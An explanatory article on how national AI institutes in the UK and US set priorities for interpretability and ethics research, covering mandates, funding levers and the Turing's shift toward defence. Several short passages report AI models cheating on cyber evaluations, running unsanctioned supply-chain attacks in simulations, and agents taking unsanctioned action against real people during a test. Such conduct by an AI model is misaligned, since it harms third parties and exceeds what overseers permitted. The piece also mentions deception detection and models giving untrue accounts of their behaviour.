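# How national AI research institutes set priorities for interpretability and AI ethics research

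## What national AI institutes are and what they study

A national AI institute is a research body, network of centres or government laboratory that a national government funds to do or organise AI research for the country. Canada released the first national AI strategy in 2017, and by 2023 more than 60 other countries had their own, according to *Turing 2.0*, the strategy of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Governments spend part of the budgets for these strategies on institutes.

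Most work at these institutes has little to do with making AI understandable or with its ethics. Britain's Alan Turing Institute forecasts sea ice and builds digital copies of patients' hearts, and some US institutes look for new materials. Interpretability and AI ethics compete with that work for money and people. Decisions about how much they get start from the institute's mandate, which is what a government or funder has formally told it to do by law, strategy, grant terms or letter. How tightly a mandate binds an institute depends a good deal on what kind of body it is.

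### Four kinds of body

The Alan Turing Institute is a standing institute, so it continues after individual projects end. It is a charity with its own trustees, staff and offices. Five universities and a public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), set it up as a joint venture in 2015. It began with data science and added AI two years later, according to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. In the year to March 2025 it received £48.97m and spent £58.13m, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. About half of its income came from government grants and another quarter from government contracts.

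The United States has a network instead. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across the sciences, invites groups of universities to compete, and each winning group runs an AI institute for about five years before it has to seek renewal. The first institutes started in 2020. By July 2025 the network had 29 institutes with about 1,000 faculty, students and staff, or about 35 per institute, according to NSF AIVO (2025), the hub that connects them. Johnson (2026), in *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*, reports a single award of $18.4m, running through 2031, for an institute that studies online education for adults. The network has no common laboratory, and NSF steers it mainly through what it asks for in each competition. Some of the money comes through co-funding, in which companies or foundations add money or computing power to a public programme.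 Capital One and Intel, for example, joined NSF in a $100m round in July 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, is a government laboratory within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023, and its researchers work for the government they advise. AISI says it receives £66m a financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. AI companies let it test leading models before release. In October 2026 the government announced another £120m for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Australia and Canada also have safety institutes, and CAISI, a US government body, runs some tests jointly with AISI.

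The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, has no laboratories. It hires programme managers for a few years at a time. Each manager designs a programme with a technical goal and an end date, pays outside teams to pursue the goal, and then closes the programme. DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran this way from 2017 to 2021. DARPA is not quite a national AI institute, since AI is only one of its fields, but it funds the same research and can drop a subject faster than a standing institute can. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is newer and similar. Its programme directors define the areas where they think a breakthrough would matter most, and it was funding nearly 200 teams according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25*.

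### Interpretability and explainability

Interpretability researchers study an AI system's internal workings or behaviour to learn how it produces its outputs. Explainability is the older and broader aim of giving people who use a system, or are affected by it, understandable reasons for its outputs. Many people use the two words interchangeably, so applicants may misunderstand which one a funder means.

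Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications and refuses someone a loan. The applicant needs a reason she can act on or dispute, not the model's arithmetic. In a useful letter, the bank would explain that her card debt counted most against her, that the model would have approved the same application with £3,000 less card debt, and how to get a person to review the case.

A researcher inspecting the same model might worry instead that, for example, it infers applicants' ethnicity from their postcodes and spending, although the form doesn't include it. To score an application, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. The researcher trains a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict ethnicity from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about ethnicity, but the model may not use it. The researcher therefore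 removes the pattern that the probe found, runs the same applications again and checks whether the decisions change. If they do, the model was using that information, which is a problem for the bank that the applicant could not have discovered from her letter.

The letter about card debt may be clear and sincere but still wrong about what drove the score. A researcher could also map the whole model and have nothing to offer the applicant. Funding one kind of work therefore doesn't mean an institute has covered the other.

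The Turing's best-known work here is Project ExplAIn, guidance for organisations on explaining AI decisions to the people affected, such as applicants. It produced the guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. In *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder to which EPSRC belongs, calls this the first and most-cited national guidance of its kind, though UKRI was praising its own investment.

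AISI works on the researcher's side and defines interpretability more narrowly. AISI's *Interpretability* uses the word to mean access to a model's internal mechanisms, in large part as a way to spot deception, and lists lie detection as the first problem. Probes are a basic tool here too, but it is harder to tell what they have found. A probe may have picked up what the model itself treats as true, or only what it treats as the user's belief. According to AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job advertisement, the institute's Model Transparency team uses such methods to look for misalignment (behaviour or aims at odds with what people intended) that tests of behaviour alone would miss.

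This kind of work requires white-box access, which is permission and the ability to inspect a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and internal activations as well as its answers. The researcher at the bank had this access, which someone typing questions into a company's chatbot doesn't have.

### AI ethics research

AI ethics research covers fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of AI. Philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists all do this research, and they would ask different things about the refused loan. A philosopher might ask what fairness between groups requires. This is hard to answer because, if two groups repay at different rates, a lender can't give them both equal approval rates and equal error rates unless its predictions are unrelated to who repays. A lawyer would ask who is responsible for a wrong refusal and how the applicant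 can appeal. A sociologist might interview people who had been refused loans, and a computer scientist might measure the gap between groups and try to build a model that narrows it.

Publications on fairness and transparency at ethics-related conferences increased fivefold after 2014, according to AI Index figures that the Alan Turing Institute cites.

An institute's use of the word "ethics" is not a reliable sign of whether it does ethics research. The Turing lists ethics among its stated aims. NSF presented an earlier round, $140m for seven institutes, as research that promotes ethical and trustworthy AI, but gave the aims of its $100m round in 2025 as open innovation, an AI-ready workforce and US competitiveness. None of the six risk domains in AISI's *Our Research Agenda* is called ethics, yet its Human Influence team studies how AI systems could manipulate people and why some users form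 one-sided emotional bonds with them. The team has also surveyed more than a thousand people on whether chatbots should behave like humans. Much of this work would count as ethics or social science in a university. Comparing institutes by searching for the word "ethics" will therefore understate AISI's work and may well overstate that of others.

### How the money reaches researchers

A core grant is public money that funds an institute's running for several years rather than a single project. The Alan Turing Institute's core grant is £100m over five years, or about £20m a year. This covers roughly a third of the institute's spending, and the rest has to come from contracts, partners and other grants. Because that other money is usually tied to a specific research question, the core grant affects what the institute studies more than its share of the budget suggests.

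Funders award other money through calls, which are published invitations to apply, with rules and deadlines. EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)*, for example, was open only to consortia with a record of leading fundamental AI research. The first research grant covers 18 months from May 2026 and a full cost of up to £7.5m, of which EPSRC pays at most 80%. A separate grant of up to £1.9m pays for six years of training. If the lab then passes a stage-gate review, the investment can grow to £32m over six years.

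A call for proposals often has one or more themes that proposals must fit. If the theme is interpretability, a proposal on faster chips is ineligible however good it is. Most funders choose among the eligible proposals by peer review. Other researchers in the field read and score them, and the funder works down the ranking until the money runs out. This takes time, and UKRI aims to cut grant processing times by at least half under its five-year plan, partly by testing distributed peer review, in which the applicants in a round assess one another's proposals.

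In directed research, the funder chooses the question, while in investigator-led research, researchers propose questions and their peers judge them. UKRI promises to keep investing in investigator-led research at scale. AISI's in-house programme is mostly directed, and its managers prioritise risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced systems make worse.

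AISI runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It publishes a list of problems, including interpretability, and marks which have an existing literature and which have no prior work that it knows of. Applicants say which problem they would tackle and how. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and put the programme's total funding, including partners' money, at £27m.

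### Why states pay, and whether they can keep up

Companies have the largest models and the biggest teams, and several do their own interpretability research, so it is reasonable to ask why taxpayers should pay for more.

The Turing's strategy justifies the institute partly on the grounds that it is a charity, free of commercial incentives. It also cites the view that some problems are too large and complex for universities but too long-term for loose networks. The point about incentives seems to me to need little defence where a company's own product is at issue. A company has good reasons to study its models, fewer to publish that one misbehaves, and hardly any to work out what obligations a bank has to someone it refuses a loan.

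AISI chooses its work partly by considering whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solution. It develops its scenarios of AI-assisted crime with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security partners, and it keeps some methods and aims secret, which a university could not easily do. Ministers also want advice from people who have tested the models themselves. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software on which others rely) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Two months earlier, it had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A developer might have found and published the same things, but a government that relied on developers would have had to wait to learn whether they would.

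One objection is that public institutes cannot keep up with AI companies. Figures in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) support this. In spring 2025, a Turing team spent six weeks on a government commission to find out how small a capable language model can be. It built one with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that came close to the best models of the day on one task, answering health queries. The institute cites an estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which would make it 600 times as large. There is a similar imbalance in interpretability. AISI cites three papers as examples of expensive methods that could greatly advance understanding of how models work internally, and researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, led all three.

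Nor can a public laboratory simply demand to see a company's model. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has hired from OpenAI and Google, and that other countries are starting to treat it as an example to follow. Studying a model also costs far less than training one. Some developers publish the weights of strong models, so anyone with the computers to run those models can inspect them. In 2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

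How much a six-month lag matters depends on whether findings from weaker models apply to stronger ones, which AISI lists as an unsolved problem for lie detection. If they do, a public team can do useful interpretability research on open models. Otherwise, useful work requires white-box access to the newest systems, and the companies decide who gets it. Ethics research depends much less on access to the newest systems. The model a bank uses to refuse a loan is probably small and old, and the hard part is getting the bank to let researchers examine it.

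Keeping up with advances in AI also carries risks. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents it was running took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Some critics say the money is badly spent. Reviewers found the Turing's value for money "not yet satisfactory" and wanted national resilience, security and defence at the core of its mission, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Some people had called for the government to wind the institute down. More recently, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported "positive progress". These assessments suggest that an institute with about £20m a year in core funding cannot work in every field and expect to contribute much to each, though they are not evidence against public research on interpretability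 or ethics as such.

### The main bodies in the UK and the US

The budgets below measure different things. The Turing's figure is income from all sources, AISI's is its yearly funding, and NSF's is one round of awards spread over several years.

| Body | Country and type | Founded | Budget | Stated remit on interpretability and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | UK, standing institute | 2015 | £48.97m income in the year to March 2025, including part of a £100m five-year core grant | Ethical development of AI among its strategic aims; guidance on explainability |
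| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK, government laboratory | 2023 | £66m a year; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | Interpretability to detect deception and hidden capabilities; no ethics domain, but work on human influence and societal resilience |
| NSF AI Institutes | US, network of centres | 2020 | $100m round in July 2025 for five institutes and a hub | Ethical and trustworthy AI in an earlier $140m round; neither subject among the headline aims of the 2025 round |
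| DARPA | US, agency with time-limited programmes | 1958 | Set programme by programme | No standing remit on either; Explainable AI programme, 2017–2021 |

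## How governments set and change an institute's mandate

In March 2023 the Alan Turing Institute planned to apply AI to defence, the environment and health, with ethics as part of all three. By April 2026 reviewers wanted it to have a single mission focused on national resilience, security and defence. Ministers and funders brought about this change through a grant, two reviews and a letter, without a new law. Over the same period, the institute dropped or paused projects on bias, human rights and other social effects of AI.

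### Six levers

A government has about six ways to change what an institute studies. This section lists them from weakest to strongest, based on how quickly and reliably each one changes what researchers at an existing institute do.

A national AI strategy names the fields a government wants to prioritize. It doesn't bind anyone outside government, but institutes that depend on public funding tend to follow it. The Alan Turing Institute, for example, chose its three fields to match national priorities.

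Statutes are binding, but legislators seldom write research topics into them. They mostly use them to set out who may spend public money, on what terms and with what powers. Lacking a power can limit an institute's research as much as being forbidden to study a topic. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

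Grant conditions give funders more control over an institute's work, because a funder can withhold money until the institute meets them. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), conducted by an independent panel, set out three tiers of demands. The Turing had to meet four conditions, or agree a timetable for meeting them, before EPSRC released more core funding. EPSRC would then judge the institute's performance partly on how it handled a longer list of recommendations. The panel attached no consequence to the remaining "suggested actions".

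A periodic review can reconsider an institute's purpose, whereas grant conditions apply only to a single grant. Reviewers only advise, but they make the institute defend its whole programme at once, and a minister who wants change can then cite their findings as independent.

A minister's letter has no legal force over a charity like the Turing, whose trustees decide how to run it. Trustees still heed such letters because most of the Turing's income comes from government, so displeasing a minister puts far more funding at risk than the core grant.

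A government's strongest means of influencing an institute is the threat to withdraw its funding. It rarely has to carry out the threat, because doubt about next year's budget is damaging enough. For a couple of years before the 2023 review, EPSRC had paid the Alan Turing Institute's core funding one year at a time, and the review panel found that the institute could not build multi-year programmes without taking on significant risk.

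These distinctions matter less for a government laboratory. AISI sits inside a department, so ministers can change its remit by announcing a new one.

### The Haldane principle

British researchers who object to this kind of steering usually appeal to the Haldane principle, the idea that researchers, not ministers, should choose research projects. It takes its name from a 1918 government report. The Soft Machines blog post *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* distinguishes a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, which many elite scientists like, nobody outside science should steer research. The weak version, which recent governments have favoured, leaves individual proposals to peer reviewers but says politicians may decide larger questions of strategy.

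Parliament put something close to the weak version into law in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. The Act's definition of the principle covers only decisions on individual research proposals, which funders should preferably make after evaluating each proposal's quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review. Under section 103, the minister must "have regard to" the principle when making grants to UKRI, setting their terms or giving UKRI directions, where these concern the work of its research councils. The minister must therefore take the principle into account but may still decide against it.

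Whether this protects a national institute depends on what the minister does. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair asking the institute to focus on defence. He was not making a grant to UKRI or directing it, so on the wording of section 103 the duty did not arise. He also named a field rather than ruling on a proposal.

If he had gone further and directed UKRI to stop paying the core grant, he would have had to consider the principle, because EPSRC is one of UKRI's councils. But the principle is a rule about individual proposals, and it doesn't fit a core grant well because the institute picks its projects after winning the grant. The institute's best legal argument, though a weak one, is probably that the core grant was itself a proposal, because an expert panel had evaluated the institute's plans before EPSRC committed the money.

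Times Higher Education's *Kendall* reports that Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle in September 2025, says ministers do not breach the principle by directing research spending. She is right under the weak version of the principle, because she was defending choices such as raising public research spending on AI from £600m to £1.6bn, which is a decision about a field.

Decisions that are narrower than choosing a field but broader than choosing a proposal are harder to classify. In his letter, Kyle also promised that government would give the Turing "refreshed high-quality research problems" for its next funding period. If a minister names the field and officials supply the problems, researchers can still choose their methods and colleagues, but they lose most of their choice of question. This is directed research by any ordinary definition, and section 103 probably allows it.

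The principle also restricts only ministers, so researchers cannot appeal to it when their own managers close their projects, as happened at the Turing.

### Turing 2.0 and the first review

The Alan Turing Institute's 2023 strategy, Turing 2.0, organised research around three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and the transformation of healthcare. The plan used objectives and key results, a management method that ties each aim to a measurable outcome (Alan Turing Institute, 2023).

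The strategy treated ethics differently. One of its three goals was an informed public conversation about AI, including its social and ethical sides, and the first of its ten principles was to "lead responsibly". Ethics was therefore meant to influence all the institute's work rather than be a research area of its own, an arrangement many ethicists would prefer to a separate department. But once managers had to match projects to challenges, ethics projects had no challenge of their own.

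The EPSRC panel examined the institute between May and December 2023. It found strong evidence of high-quality research, citing work on verifying the fairness of AI models among other examples, and thought the strategy's vision appropriate for the next five years. It mainly criticised the institute's governance. Under the founding agreement, each board member could veto decisions, which slowed change, and the founding universities kept their influence over the board although they no longer provided core funding. Researchers elsewhere felt excluded, and some saw the institute as a competitor for grants.

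The panel also had trouble working out how the Turing had spent its core funding. It received no financial plan for the next five years, and it could not tell from the strategy which older activities would stop.

The panel thought a national institute needed, among other things, independence from companies and other vested interests. It said this meant a more varied board on which nobody held a veto. On government, it asked only for clarity about whether the institute was to give advice or carry out commissioned research. The Turing rewrote its constitution to satisfy the panel, and by March 2024 its chief executive, Jean Innes, had reported that the main changes were in place. The changes reduced the universities' control over the institute but did not protect it from ministers.

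The panel called the ethics team's work integral to the institute but worried that nobody had explained how it would fit into Turing 2.0. It also warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation. It wanted researchers to build ethical findings into the institute's own programmes routinely, but made this a suggested action, the lowest of its three tiers. Promoting responsible AI across the country was a recommendation, one tier higher. The four conditions for funding included a business plan listing the activities the institute would discontinue or repurpose. The Turing therefore had to decide what to stop before it could count on its funding, but it could act on the ethics proposals later.

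The panel recommended funding of at least £15m a year, the level at the time, for at least five years. The government exceeded that minimum with the £100m investment that the Chancellor announced in 2024. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* describes the investment as money for the three challenges, backed by fundamental research and by activity to give the UK "a fair digital society". That phrase was the closest the public description of the grant came to an ethics mandate.

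### The minister's letter and the closures

The Turing began making cuts before Kyle wrote to it. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders. In March 2025 Innes told the Financial Times that the institute would concentrate on a small number of problems. In April its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would take forward 22 of its 104 projects, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. On 19 May Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the government about the cuts in the House of Lords. The science minister, Lord Vallance, began his reply by citing the £20.4bn allocated to research and development that year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025).

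Kyle then wrote to the institute in July, asking it to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" (AI that the country can build and run for itself) and to appoint executives with a suitable background (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). He wrote that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus (Computer Weekly, *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*). In return, the government would maintain its defence and security research funding at the Turing for three years and place more defence and security staff there.

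People disagreed about whether this was a threat. Kyle wrote that the Turing "should continue to receive the funding needed" to carry out its reforms. But he warned that government could review the longer-term arrangement the following year, and made further investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* described this as a threat to withdraw funding, and staff took it the same way. A five-year grant that a minister may reopen after two years gives an institute much less certainty than the panel had wanted.

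In August, The Guardian's *Staff at UK’s top AI institute complain to watchdog about its internal culture* (2025) listed some of the projects the institute was ending or suspending. About 50 staff, a tenth of the workforce, had received notice that their jobs were at risk.

| Subject of the project | Decision | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias in the outcomes of AI systems | Drop | AI ethics research |
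| How AI might affect human rights and democracy | Pause | AI ethics research |
| A global approach to AI ethics | Pause | AI ethics research |
| Detecting online harms with AI | Close | AI applied to a social problem |
| AI tools for policymakers on housing inequality and affordability | Close | AI applied to a social problem |
| Effects of major policies, such as lockdowns, on health inequality | Close | Data science applied to a social problem |
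| AI analysis of how government and the media interact | Close | AI applied to a social problem |

Only three of the seven are strictly AI ethics research, and the institute paused two of those. In the other four, researchers used AI or data to study housing, health, politics or online abuse. Critics tended to overstate the loss to ethics research by counting all seven as lost ethics work, though their count fairly describes the loss to research on society.

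In September a member of the Lords asked about a possible larger closure, that of the institute's Public Policy Programme. Work by the Turing's policy researchers had been used outside universities. The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted their method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Public policy impacts*. One of the paused studies was also about human rights.

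The letter is unlikely to explain all of this, because the institute had settled on 22 projects by April, three months before Kyle wrote, and had promised a narrower programme as early as 2023. But the letter may well have influenced which subjects the institute was willing to keep or revive. After Innes resigned in September, Turing leaders allegedly told a staff meeting that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). If this second-hand account is accurate, managers were choosing subjects based on what they thought ministers wanted, so a minister could influence the institute's research without naming specific projects.

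The institute's other funders also mattered. In August Innes and the chair, Doug Gurr, agreed to "step up" defence work. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that they also promised to continue high-impact work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions and the interests of their philanthropic and private funders. The pledge did not mention ethics or social research. Unlike work backed by a hospital or a weather service, research on bias in other people's AI systems rarely has a customer to argue for it and perhaps pay for it.

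### From three challenges to one mission

The programme the institute launched in October 2025 turned less towards defence than Kyle's letter suggested. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) describes missions to cut emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure and to use digital copies of hearts in treating critically ill patients, as well as a new mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyber attacks. The programme therefore kept all three of the 2023 challenges. The board also asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, to advise on how the institute could support defence and intelligence.

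By then the Turing had removed 78 projects from its portfolio. That total includes projects that had finished and others that the institute had spun out, so it doesn't show how many the institute ended early, though news reports often treat all 78 as cuts. It is also slightly lower than the 82 implied by Girolami's figures in April.

The next review, published in April 2026, went further than the programme. The reviewers found that the Turing's value for money and overall strategic alignment were "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI, they called for a single mission and clearer ways of setting priorities. They also wanted the institute to agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC and to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny. The word "reinstate" suggests that such advice had lapsed, which is worrying in an institute that had just discarded most of its portfolio.

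The two reviews differed partly because the standard had changed. In 2023 the panel approved of three challenges. In 2026, after a minister had said that defence should come first, the reviewers found the alignment of a more focused institute unsatisfactory. An institute can lose marks for alignment while doing exactly what it promised, if the government now wants something different. This does not make the 2026 verdict unfair, because some of the complaints about governance and money were the same as in 2023, and the institute had had more than two years to deal with them.

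UKRI gave the Alan Turing Institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and measures of success for outsiders to assess. In a 2026 advertisement for a chief scientific officer, the institute described itself as addressing "systems-wide resilience challenges" with the help of the security community. The new officer will shape the research agenda, but within a mission that reviewers and ministers have largely settled. On 30 November, Times Higher Education reported "positive progress" in value for money, which does not show whether the institute was right to drop some of its research.

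### The argument over focus

Ministers argued that the Turing was spreading its resources over too many projects. In September 2025 Vallance called for a shift from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The institute's spending figures support his argument. It spent £58m in the year to March 2025, including offices and administration, which spread evenly would give about £560,000 to each of 104 projects or about £2.6m to each of 22. The 2023 panel had also heard complaints that the institute duplicated universities' work, although other witnesses told it the opposite.

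Supporters outside government were blunter. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cited criticism that the institute had done little for British AI and had failed to prepare ministers for major advances, and it attributed the latest complaints to staff who had lost their projects. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told the BBC that the country was in an AI arms race and that the change was a good idea. Palantir supplies data software to the armed forces, so he is not a neutral observer, but others also thought that defence had become more urgent.

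Clement-Jones accused the government of using defence research as "cover for broader institutional failure". He did not object to such research in itself, but he called the idea of near-exclusive defence work a perversion of the institute's original mission. He wanted the Turing to give government "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. A staff member who had consulted colleagues told Times Higher Education that focusing on one area was too narrow for a national institute, because AI is useful in so many. Staff also had grievances about management, and some alleged a culture of "fear, exclusion, and defensiveness" in a complaint to the Charity Commission. The Turing replied that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint had found no concerns.

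The case for fewer projects seems strong, but it does not determine which ones to keep. An institute with three or four missions could make independent advice on AI ethics one of them. That would meet Kyle's test that the Turing should do research that industry and individual universities cannot or would not do. Ministers and the 2026 reviewers preferred defence because they judged national security to be the greater need. That is a defensible political judgment, but a government that makes it should acknowledge it openly.

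On 18 September 2025, Vallance said that government was working with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute to deliver the Secretary of State's vision. Two days earlier, asked about staff complaints, he had replied that the Turing was "an independent organisation" responsible for dealing with them. The day after, asked about the Public Policy Programme, he said that the institute was independent and was handling its consultations on closures internally. Parallel Parliament records both replies. The three answers are consistent, and together they mean that ministers set the institute's direction while its trustees answered for the consequences.

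A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Times Higher Education that it was fair for government to have "some kind of input on its future" because the institute relied heavily on public funding. Critics objected to how much input ministers had and to the lack of any settled limit on it, though few would dispute that government should have some.

### From AI safety to AI security

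The UK had changed its other main AI body much more easily. In February 2025 Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There was no consultation like the Turing's, and no board to persuade, because the institute is part of the department.

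Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change. That is plausible, because AISI had concentrated on severe risks from the start. If he was right, the announcement mostly confirmed the existing limits of its work. But with the exclusion now in writing, a manager at AISI who wanted to study whether models treat ethnic groups differently would have to explain why a subject that ministers had ruled out as a focus deserved money.

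AISI continued its interpretability research, looking inside models for deception and hidden capabilities, which fits a security remit easily. It also continued its research on manipulation and on emotional attachment to chatbots, which researchers could present as risks to the public. Bias was harder to present as a public risk, or at least the government had decided not to present it that way.

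### Changes in the United States

In March 2025, Wired reported that the US government had changed its agreement for outside partners of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The new text removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills and work sought from partners, and added a request to help reduce "ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth.

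Changing the contract was a quiet way to redirect research, and possibly an effective one. Partners could see that the institute no longer wanted fairness work from them, so no official had to cancel a project. Researchers elsewhere could also infer from the contract what to propose.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now runs tests with AISI. The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These priorities closely resemble those in the British announcement four months earlier, which named the same types of weapon.

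On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it would end existing grants that did not match its priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Within weeks it had terminated more than a thousand across the sciences. Peer reviewers had recommended these projects, and researchers had hired people to carry them out. But federal grant terms let an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, so peer review gave researchers only limited protection. Some got their money back through the courts. In June a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers while their case continued.

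AI was a small part of this, so the total is a poor measure of what happened to AI ethics. The grounds NSF gave are more informative. Research on discrimination by algorithms or the spread of AI-generated falsehoods directly concerns the subjects NSF named, but research on how a language model stores facts does not, unless the researcher has described it as a way to find bias.

The latest change was to the name of the field. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and NSF began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its public communications. On its page now headed *Super Intelligence*, the agency claims to have invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s", when the field was called artificial intelligence. It still calls the institutes National AI Research Institutes on that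 page, and it still lists the technology's societal implications among the things it funds. So far this looks like a change of label, though applicants who are unsure whether a funder's priorities have changed along with its terms may propose safer projects.

### How interpretability fared against ethics

The clearest evidence that interpretability fared better than work on bias and fairness comes from AISI. In one announcement, its department excluded bias from the institute's focus and kept security, and the institute continued its interpretability research as part of its security work. Within six months, the US government, which had different politics, made a similar distinction. Officials removed fairness from the partner agreement in March 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan called for more interpretability research that July.

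The reported cuts at the Turing do not show whether ethics or interpretability research fared better. The Guardian named three ethics projects and no interpretability projects among those the institute dropped or paused. But it named only seven of the about 80 projects that left the institute's portfolio, and its reporters were writing for readers more likely to care about housing, health and human rights than about the internals of neural networks. The institute may also have had few interpretability projects to cut. Its guidance on explaining AI decisions is explainability work, and it came from the policy side of the institute, where staff feared closure. A fair comparison would require knowing how many projects each subject had before the cuts or, better, how much the institute spent on each before and after.

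Some ethics research also survived at The Alan Turing Institute. In March 2026 its home page still featured researchers who worked on children's rights in AI, though a home page is weak evidence of how much funding the work received.

The work that did well was work officials could present as security, which does not show that governments value interpretability for its own sake. Researchers use much the same methods to probe a bank's lending model for signs of ethnicity as they do to probe a chatbot for signs of deception. Under the remit AISI has had since February 2025, the chatbot project is central, while the bank project falls under a subject that ministers told the institute not to focus on. An institute that reports both as "interpretability" could therefore lose all its work on discrimination without any change in its figures for interpretability.

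## Choosing which interpretability questions to fund

A government that funds interpretability still has to choose which questions it wants answered. Interpretability research covers both how a model stores facts and whether it would lie to its operator, but these questions need different experiments, and a good answer to one may not help answer the other.

DARPA and AISI choose questions in very different ways. DARPA, which had already run a large programme on a similar subject, asked government users and AI companies to agree on a list. AISI starts from the argument someone would have to make to show that a system is safe, and looks for steps that nobody can yet support. Researchers have also tried asking experts to score every topic, a method that a funder could copy.

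### What DARPA learned from Explainable AI

When DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme, neural networks had recently overtaken older methods at recognising images and speech, but even their designers often couldn't say why a network gave a particular answer. DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still accurate. It also wanted explanations that helped users understand a system, manage it and trust it to the right degree. A user should be able to find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it was likely to fail, and how to correct it.

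Eleven teams worked on two kinds of task between 2017 and 2021. In one, an analyst searching through images and video had to decide which of a system's recommendations to accept. In the other, an operator had to judge an autonomous system's decisions in a simulation. A separate group reviewed what psychologists knew about explanation so that the teams would not have to guess what makes an explanation good.

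DARPA also made the teams test their explanations on people. About 12,700 took part, according to a retrospective that David Gunning, the programme's first manager, published with three colleagues in 2021. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked alone, some through a crowdsourcing website.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that gave only decisions. It was less certain whether the explanations helped them do the task. The task had to be hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading the explanations could cancel out their benefit. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases.

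If a funder had only asked people which system they liked, it would have judged nearly every explanation a success. The studies could show that an explanation helped someone, but not whether it correctly described what the model did, and that limit matters more now than it did then. An explanation can help and still be wrong, like the bank's sincere but mistaken letter about card debt.

In 2017, most of the systems DARPA had in mind made one decision at a time, and the user was the person who needed the explanation. Today's AI agents may take hundreds of steps before anyone notices a problem, and a language model can write a fluent account of its own behaviour whether or not the account is true. The person who needs the explanation is now often an investigator who has reason to doubt the model's account.

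### AI Forge and agreement among users and companies

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, argued that technologists often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. In one sentence, it called for DARPA to lead a programme with CAISI and NSF "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", but it did not define what would count as an advance.

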